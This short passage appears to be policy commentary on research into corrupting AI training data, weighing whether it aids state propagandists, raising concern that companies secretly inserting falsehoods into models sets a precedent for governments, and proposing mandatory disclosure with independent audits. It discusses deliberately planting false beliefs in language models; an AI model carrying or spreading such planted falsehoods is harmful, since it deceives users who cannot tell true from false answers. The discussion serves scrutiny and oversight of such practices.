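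Research on corrupting training data probably gives a determined state little new ability, since propagandists already know how to write consistent false accounts, and the same research produces probes that can help expose such accounts. A more worrying effect is the precedent set if respected companies secretly put falsehoods into their models for good reasons. A government can then demand the same for bad reasons, and users will have no easy way to tell the difference. A public rule requiring developers to disclose every deliberate falsehood, name its subject and give independent auditors the details would make that harder, but it would restrain only developers who obey it.
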